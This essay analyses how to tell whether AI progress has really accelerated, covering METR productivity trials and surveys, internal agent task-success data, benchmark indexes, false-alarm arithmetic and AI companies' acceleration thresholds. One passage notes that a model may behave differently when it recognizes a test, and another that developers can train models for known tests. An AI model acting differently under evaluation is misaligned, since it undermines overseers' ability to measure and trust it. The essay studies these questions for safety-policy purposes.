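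Epoch AI has tried measuring software output by estimated human working time instead of lines of code. Three AI models read each change to a company's software and estimate how long it would have taken a person, and Epoch uses the median. If the models consistently overestimate these times, the trend stays the same. This method should reduce the distortion from wordy code, but a change can take a person many hours and still be of little use.

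### When people judge their own speed

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Afterward the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

That result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up trial that newer models do speed developers up substantially, but the method no longer gives a reliable figure for the speedup. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the trial, because they did not want to do them without AI. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer very informative.

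Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour. AI halves the time for five of them, so the total falls from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the tasks that AI would speed up, the total falls only from 6 hours to 5.5, a saving of 8%. The better AI gets, the more tasks developers will want to withhold, so a trial like this could hide a real jump.

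Surveys do not have that problem, but they depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median reported speedup was threefold, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may spend some of the time they save on quick jobs that were not worth doing before, which would explain the difference. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

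Respondents also put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. They gave both answers in 2026, so they may have misremembered their gains as a steady climb. METR's trial found that AI was slowing at least some developers down in early 2025. The reported rise would still be real if respondents exaggerated both figures by the same factor, but they may not have. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

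Transcripts of people's work with AI are another source of evidence. METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 of them from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. Those figures cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so they are weak evidence of how much time AI saves across anyone's whole job.

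Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about its models. In a poll of 130 employees in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. A month earlier, the median for Opus 4.6 was two times, according to Todd. The surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, so these figures don't establish that the gain doubled in a month. METR reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk. It criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

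Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the new figure, if taken literally, would mean Anthropic valued having its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, put the real gain at about 1.6 times. Todd calculates that this would speed up AI progress only about 1.2 times, too little to account for Mythos.

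### Task lengths inside companies

The most direct of these traces is whether agents finish the work researchers give them. In its September report, OpenAI sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI system to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

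In November OpenAI followed this with a second report under the same main title. EconoTimes gives its estimates of how often agents finished without human help. The last two rows below come from drawing a curve like METR's through the first two, treating each range as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
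| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this rough estimate, the 50% length grew 2.6 times in seven months while the 80% length barely changed. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside the two ranges. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% length would hardly change. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise may not be purely a gain in capability. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code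 that runs finished models.

Naam compared internal task lengths like these with those implied by benchmarks. He converted the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into METR time horizons at 80% success. The results were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The best model from any company on September 1 had a converted time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

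These gaps are too large to ignore, but the two measures differ in several ways. The benchmark figures were converted from another index rather than measured by METR from models' performance on tasks. The two measures may also define task length differently. METR often timed people who were new to the code, and Kwa and colleagues found that such people took up to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code, the same task would look much shorter in its data, which could explain a large part of a 33-fold gap.

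Success also means something different, because METR chose tasks that it knew how to score, while a real request may be unclear or impossible. If 15% of the tasks in a company's data were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On the curve METR uses, with the slope from the earlier example, this would make the 80% length about four times shorter but the 50% length only 1.4 times shorter. If 20% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent could reach 80% only by completing every possible task. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison.

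So the ratios of 33 and 41 show that a time horizon is a bad guide to how long an agent can work alone in a real research group, which is what many forecasts use it for, but they do not show that METR's horizons are 33 or 41 times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. A fixed difference in how people time tasks cannot explain a widening gap, but it could result from researchers giving agents harder work or from a real lack of progress in reliability.

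Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) similarly quotes an OpenAI statement that "humans are still central to AI development". Anthropic published a more impressive number, a 76% success rate in May on its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. But it sorted tasks by type rather than length and had Claude judge the results, so its number can't be compared with OpenAI's.

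### When a trace can settle the question

A record of real work can confirm a jump if the work stays the same and only the model changes. Anthropic came close to this by replaying 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a bad next step. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what to do next, and another copy of Claude, with access to the outcome, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. The test compares the models fairly with each other, but not with people in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. To show a jump, the gain would also have to exceed what the trend in earlier models predicted. Companies could run the same test on a fixed sample of ordinary requests, and changing habits or prices could not affect the result.

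Traces are better evidence against claims about effects than against claims about ability. If AI had made all of a company's research four times as fast, finished results should eventually increase. If they stay flat for longer than projects normally take, the claim is wrong, even if staff report a speedup in surveys. OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rules out the claim that its agents could reliably do a day's research alone in October. Neither finding would rule out a jump in a skill such as coding, because other steps could be limiting the output.

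Revenue, user numbers and token usage usually can't confirm a jump in capability or rule one out. They rise when a product spreads, even if the model hasn't improved, and a shortage of computing power holds them down. They also don't reflect a company's best model if the company hasn't released it. They are useful mainly when customers buy the same service at a steady price and the supplier has spare capacity, which has rarely been true in 2026.

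## Combining evidence to decide whether a jump is real

A change in the tests and a change in release habits can both produce a false jump, but researchers can tell them apart by checking for evidence that would differ between the two. If the jump appeared because a developer had been holding models back, adding its unreleased models to the graph will turn it into a steady climb. The jump will remain after those models are added if it came from a change in the tests.

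### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Fixed old tests | Finer scores for the same answers | Unreleased models, dated by completion | One developer at a time | The same real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real jump | One unusually large gain | The gain remains | The gain remains but comes earlier | Starts at one developer, and others may follow | More tasks succeed |
| Real acceleration | Steeper slope | Steeper slope | Steeper slope | Steeper slope at one or more developers | Success rates rise faster than before |
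| Scoring effect | Leap in pass-or-fail scores | Smooth rise at the old pace | The leap remains | Each developer leaps at about the same skill level | Leap only where a nearly right answer is useless |
| Bent scale | Steady progress | The bend remains | The bend remains | Each trend bends at about the same score | No change of pace |
| Release timing | Leap at release | Leap at release | Steady progress | Leap only where release habits changed | Leap for customers, steady progress for the developer's staff |
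| Better elicitation | The old model gains too, if rerun with the new setup | The gain remains | Older unreleased models gain too | Gain wherever testers adopt the new setup | Gain only if workers use the same setup |
| Wider adoption | No change | No change | No change | Sales rise but scores do not | More use, same success rate |

Several explanations can be true at once, since a better model may also come with better tools and arrive after an unusual delay. Some are also hard to tell apart. A real jump and better elicitation look the same until somebody reruns the old model with the new elicitation methods. The main way to tell a distorted scale from a real acceleration is to compare scores on fixed old tests, but the newest models already score near the maximum on many of those, so there is little room to show a gain.

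An outsider can use the table to rule out some explanations for Anthropic's speed-up in 2026, but not all of them. Release timing cannot fully explain it because, as Mowshowitz points out, the unreleased models strengthened the case for an acceleration. Wider adoption would not have changed benchmark scores. Outsiders cannot check for a scoring effect, because they don't have the models' answers. Evidence from real work also helps little. METR (2026) calls its follow-up trial with software developers "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup from AI has grown, partly because a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably changed who took part.

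Individual developers' trends give some evidence against a bent scale. If a section of the scale were stretched, every company's trend should bend at the same score, whatever the date. The first reasoning models, from OpenAI, start at about 137 on the public ECI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 138 in February 2025 on Anthropic's version of the index. If the scale were stretched above that level, Anthropic's trend should have bent early in 2025, but it bent late that year. This is only moderate evidence, because the two indexes are not directly comparable and the dates of the bends are rough. It also doesn't rule out a second stretched section higher up.

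### How much to believe one alarm

In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, a test for acceleration raised a false alarm in 38% of the histories that had none. To work out how much to believe an alarm from such a test, a forecaster needs two more numbers. One is the prior, the chance of an acceleration before anyone looks at the data. The other is the detection rate, the chance that the test reacts when an acceleration is real. For illustration, suppose the prior is 20% and the detection rate is 90%. Then:

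chance that the alarm is right = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary cases, of which 200 contain a real acceleration:

| | Real acceleration | No acceleration | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One alarm | 180 | 304 | 37% |
| Two alarms from independent tests | 162 | 116 | 58% |
| Two alarms, where the second test repeats 70% of the first one's false alarms | 162 | 213 | 43% |
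| Two alarms from tests with exactly the same flaw | 180 | 304 | 37% |

The second independent test cuts the false alarms from 304 to 116. A second test with the same flaw as the first would flag exactly the same cases, so it would not remove any false alarms.

Improving one test can help more than adding another. If the false-alarm rate fell from 38% to 5%, a single alarm would raise the probability that the jump is real to 82%. The prior also matters a great deal. Someone who started at 50% would reach 70% after one alarm at the original 38% rate, so two careful people can disagree about the same graph. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A forecaster with that expectation would reasonably want more evidence of a doubling than one who had expected it.

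The absence of an alarm is also evidence against a jump, but only if the test would probably have detected a real one. Suppose one test raises an alarm and a second, independent test does not. If the second test detects 90% of accelerations, the chance that the acceleration is real falls from 37% to 9%. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls to 32%. WeirdML is probably closer to the second case because it has only a short record before reasoning models.

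### Do the ECI and time horizons confirm each other?

Progress on both measures appears to speed up in 2024, and the measures agree closely about individual models. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with published time horizons and keeping the rest to check the fit. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%.

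Two measures can agree closely without sharing a fault, as two good thermometers do because both follow the temperature. But the ECI and time horizons might go wrong at the same time, because they cover many of the same models, rely on tasks that a computer can check, and assume an S-shaped curve. The same distortion of scale could then bend both trends.

Time horizons add some evidence beyond the ECI because they use measurements of how long people take to complete tasks, which the ECI doesn't, and because METR tries to run every model on the same suite instead of joining scattered scores. A mistake in how Epoch joins benchmarks would therefore not affect METR's graph. In the illustration, the probability given both alarms should be higher than the 37% for one alarm and lower than the 58% for two independent alarms. It is probably closer to 37%, because the most plausible faults would affect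 both measures.

That is not an estimate of the chance that the 2024 acceleration was real. The trends also predicted later models well, and o1 clearly outscored the best non-reasoning model however the scale is stretched. But a forecaster who has already counted the ECI should give time horizons less than full weight. Human grading of work that calls for judgment would be a more independent check, because both the tasks and the scoring would differ.

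### Ways to expose a shared fault

A negative control is something that a measurement fault would affect but the supposed cause would not. Archaeologists used volcanic deposits as one when they estimated how many old sites had disappeared.

Two old AI models can serve as a control, since the true gap between them is fixed once their developers stop training them. Suppose the older benchmarks put one model 10 points above the other, and the newer benchmarks put it 15 points above. The newer part of the scale would then be stretched by half, so an apparent speed-up of the same size would not be evidence of a real jump. Analysts would have to leave both models out when estimating the benchmarks' slopes, because otherwise the fit could hide the discrepancy. Both models would also need to score well away from zero and the maximum on both sets of benchmarks.

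Blind reanalysis deals with the analyst's own expectations. Small decisions can create a bend, and people who know which result they expect may settle on the decisions that produce it. One such decision is how to correct for guessing. In its April study, Epoch AI used this correction for WeirdML:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

Suppose three successive models score 30%, 60% and 90% on a test where guessing earns 25% and faulty questions limit the score to 95%. The corrected scores are 7%, 50% and 93%. On an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, these are equally far apart, which means steady progress. Without the correction, the second step looks 43% bigger than the first on the same curve.

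An analyst could make all such decisions on data with the dates and model names hidden. The analyst could also mix a graph of the real history with nine graphs of simulated histories that contain no acceleration, then ask someone who hasn't seen the real graph to pick the one with the clearest bend. If the real history also has no acceleration and the simulations are realistic, that person has only a one-in-ten chance of picking it.

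Before seeing the result, researchers can also write down the data, method and pass mark they will use. Anterola and colleagues describe an example from biology, in which Anthropic tested how much its models improved experts' plans. The company had set a threshold of a twofold improvement beforehand. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, just short of the threshold. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

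The threshold was fixed at 2, so nobody could move it after seeing 1.97. But the trials were small and had no error ranges, so the near miss and the later fall could both have been luck. If a measured ratio of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. The plan should therefore say in advance what happens after a near miss, such as running a larger trial or taking the same precautions as if the ratio had exceeded 2.

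Finally, testers can write new tasks after all the models have finished training, then run both old and new models on them. Suppose an index puts model B 5 points above model A, and model C 10 points above B. If C's lead over B is also about twice B's lead over A on the new tasks, leaked questions and practice on familiar tests cannot explain the larger jump. The testers should decide on the mix of skills before they know where C is strong, or they may choose tasks that favor it. The check is impossible if developers retire old models without keeping them open to testers.

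### Where the comparison with archaeology works and fails

Archaeological evidence can also share a fault. Finding two traits at Blombos Cave, engraved ochre and shell beads, makes it less likely that either was a fluke. But both come from Still Bay layers, whose age is disputed. If the dates for those layers are wrong, then the ages of both the ochre and the beads are wrong, just as one faulty group of models could distort both the ECI and time horizons.

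Neither beads nor test scores are enough on their own to identify what caused a change, but AI researchers are better placed than archaeologists to find the cause. They can retest old models, and a model with public weights will be the same in ten years. They also know something about how developers built the models. A developer can train two small models that differ in only one respect and see whether that difference produces a jump, whereas archaeologists can't run a similar experiment to test the effect of a mutation on a Middle Stone Age population.

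In other ways archaeologists have an easier job. People in the Middle Stone Age did not make beads to meet archaeologists' criteria, but AI developers know the tests and can train models for them. Developers also decide which models outsiders may study and which results to publish. Erosion destroys evidence regardless of what it would have shown, whereas a company can remove the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did from METR's assessment. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower result.

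The biggest difference between archaeology and AI is how much time there is to decide. Mellars and Stringer published their volume on the human revolution in 1989, and archaeologists were still arguing about it in 2023. Little depended on a quick answer, and new excavations and dating methods kept improving the evidence. AI tests, by contrast, become less informative as models approach the maximum score. If AI progress has doubled its pace, a government that waits a year for better data will face models that have advanced as much as they previously would have in two years.

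### A threshold for the pace of progress

Some AI companies have to make this decision under their own safety policies, which set a pace of progress that requires a response. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording in July 2026. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation of research as a plausible major cause. OpenAI's was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's was progress accelerating "substantially" from historical rates, with no number given.

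They proposed a common minimum: the threshold is crossed when a company's ECI scores rise at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for at least three months. It needs only scores and dates, so outsiders could check it. They argue that it demands the same extra progress as Anthropic's threshold. Suppose the normal pace is 16 points a year:

| | Gain at the normal pace | Gain at the faster pace | Extra progress |
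|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the pace for a year | 16 points | 32 points | 16 points |
| Five times the pace for three months | 4 points | 20 points | 16 points |

The two thresholds represent the same amount of extra progress but can give different results. A company that doubled its pace and kept to it would meet Anthropic's threshold after a year but would never meet the common minimum, which requires a fivefold increase. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, so the change that led Anthropic to declare its own threshold met would not have met the common minimum.

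A short period is a reason to set the number high. If each score has a typical error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 2.8. Doubling the pace for three months adds only 4 points, which is hard to distinguish from that error, but an extra 16 points is not.

Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's index. The previous leading model, Opus 4.6, was less than three months old, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier. Scores rose by 43.6 points a year between those two models, compared with 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.66, well short of 5.

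But the answer depends on which earlier trend they use. Most of their baseline comes after an apparent acceleration in spring 2024, so it already reflects the faster pace. Epoch AI's first report of that acceleration put the previous pace of the whole frontier at 8.3 points a year. Five times that is 41.5, a threshold Mythos would have passed. The comparison is loose because it mixes two versions of the index and sets a single company against the whole industry, but it shows that the choice of baseline can decide the result.

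A policy's baseline has to stay fixed. If the pace rose by half every year and the company always compared it with the year before, the ratio would be 1.5 each time, even though after four years progress would be about five times as fast as at the start. A company can also lower its measured pace by delaying a release. If it gained 20 points in three months and held the model back for another three, its measured pace would halve. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits where companies delay release.

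They acknowledge a deeper weakness, which is that a new model's score reflects research that people and older models did before it existed. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already made 15 months of normal progress in three months, and it now has a better model to help with the next round.

The rule doesn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration, which makes it easier to apply. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for other dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, whether the speedup comes from automation or more computing power. However, a one-off gain from more computing power is much less likely than automation to cause further acceleration.

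### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's policy avoids part of this delay because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its first public sale of shares. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in the filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed enough in current models to reach that conclusion. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the filing was about where research is heading.

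Anthropic had reason not to wait for the scores. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research would speed up substantially. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR then calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97, and thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment as showing that the threshold had been crossed by then.

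Zinner also compared successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

Acting on expectations can raise the alarm earlier, but it also makes the alarm harder to check. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when. Forecasts for future models are among the evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish, so outsiders can't check them the way they can recalculate a ratio of scores. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving an auditor a dated, numerical forecast to compare with later results.

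A company might also have incentives to declare a threshold met or unmet. Meeting it could bring costly precautions, but it could also impress investors. These incentives are a good reason to want the forecast checked, though they don't show that Anthropic's judgment was wrong.

### False alarms and late ones

How sure a company or government needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If a false alarm costs F and a late one costs L, acting is worthwhile when:

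chance that the acceleration is real > F / (F + L)

If acting on a false alarm is as bad as responding late to a real jump, acting makes sense only when the chance that the jump is real exceeds 50%. If responding late is ten times as bad, a chance of about 9% is enough. In the earlier illustration, one alarm gave a 37% chance, so acting makes sense if responding late would be at least 1.7 times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

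The case for acting early is stronger when a precaution is easy to take and to reverse. Keeping better records or giving outside evaluators more access does little harm if the alarm proves false. Stopping the training of a major model is far more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence or a much worse danger. If a single threshold triggers every precaution, either the minor ones will come too late or the drastic ones too early.

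Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, three independent checks during a period of steady progress would produce at least one false alarm 76% of the time. If every alarm led to emergency measures, people would soon stop taking alarms seriously. A better response to a first alarm would be a quick check that doesn't share the test's likely faults, with a deadline for making a decision even if the result is unclear.

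The delay in 2026 seems to have done little direct harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A similar delay could do more harm next year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop progress accelerating further over the next twelve months. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

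Those findings justify the less demanding precautions now, even for someone who thinks the true speed-up is closer to 1.3 than to 2. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. Its policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.
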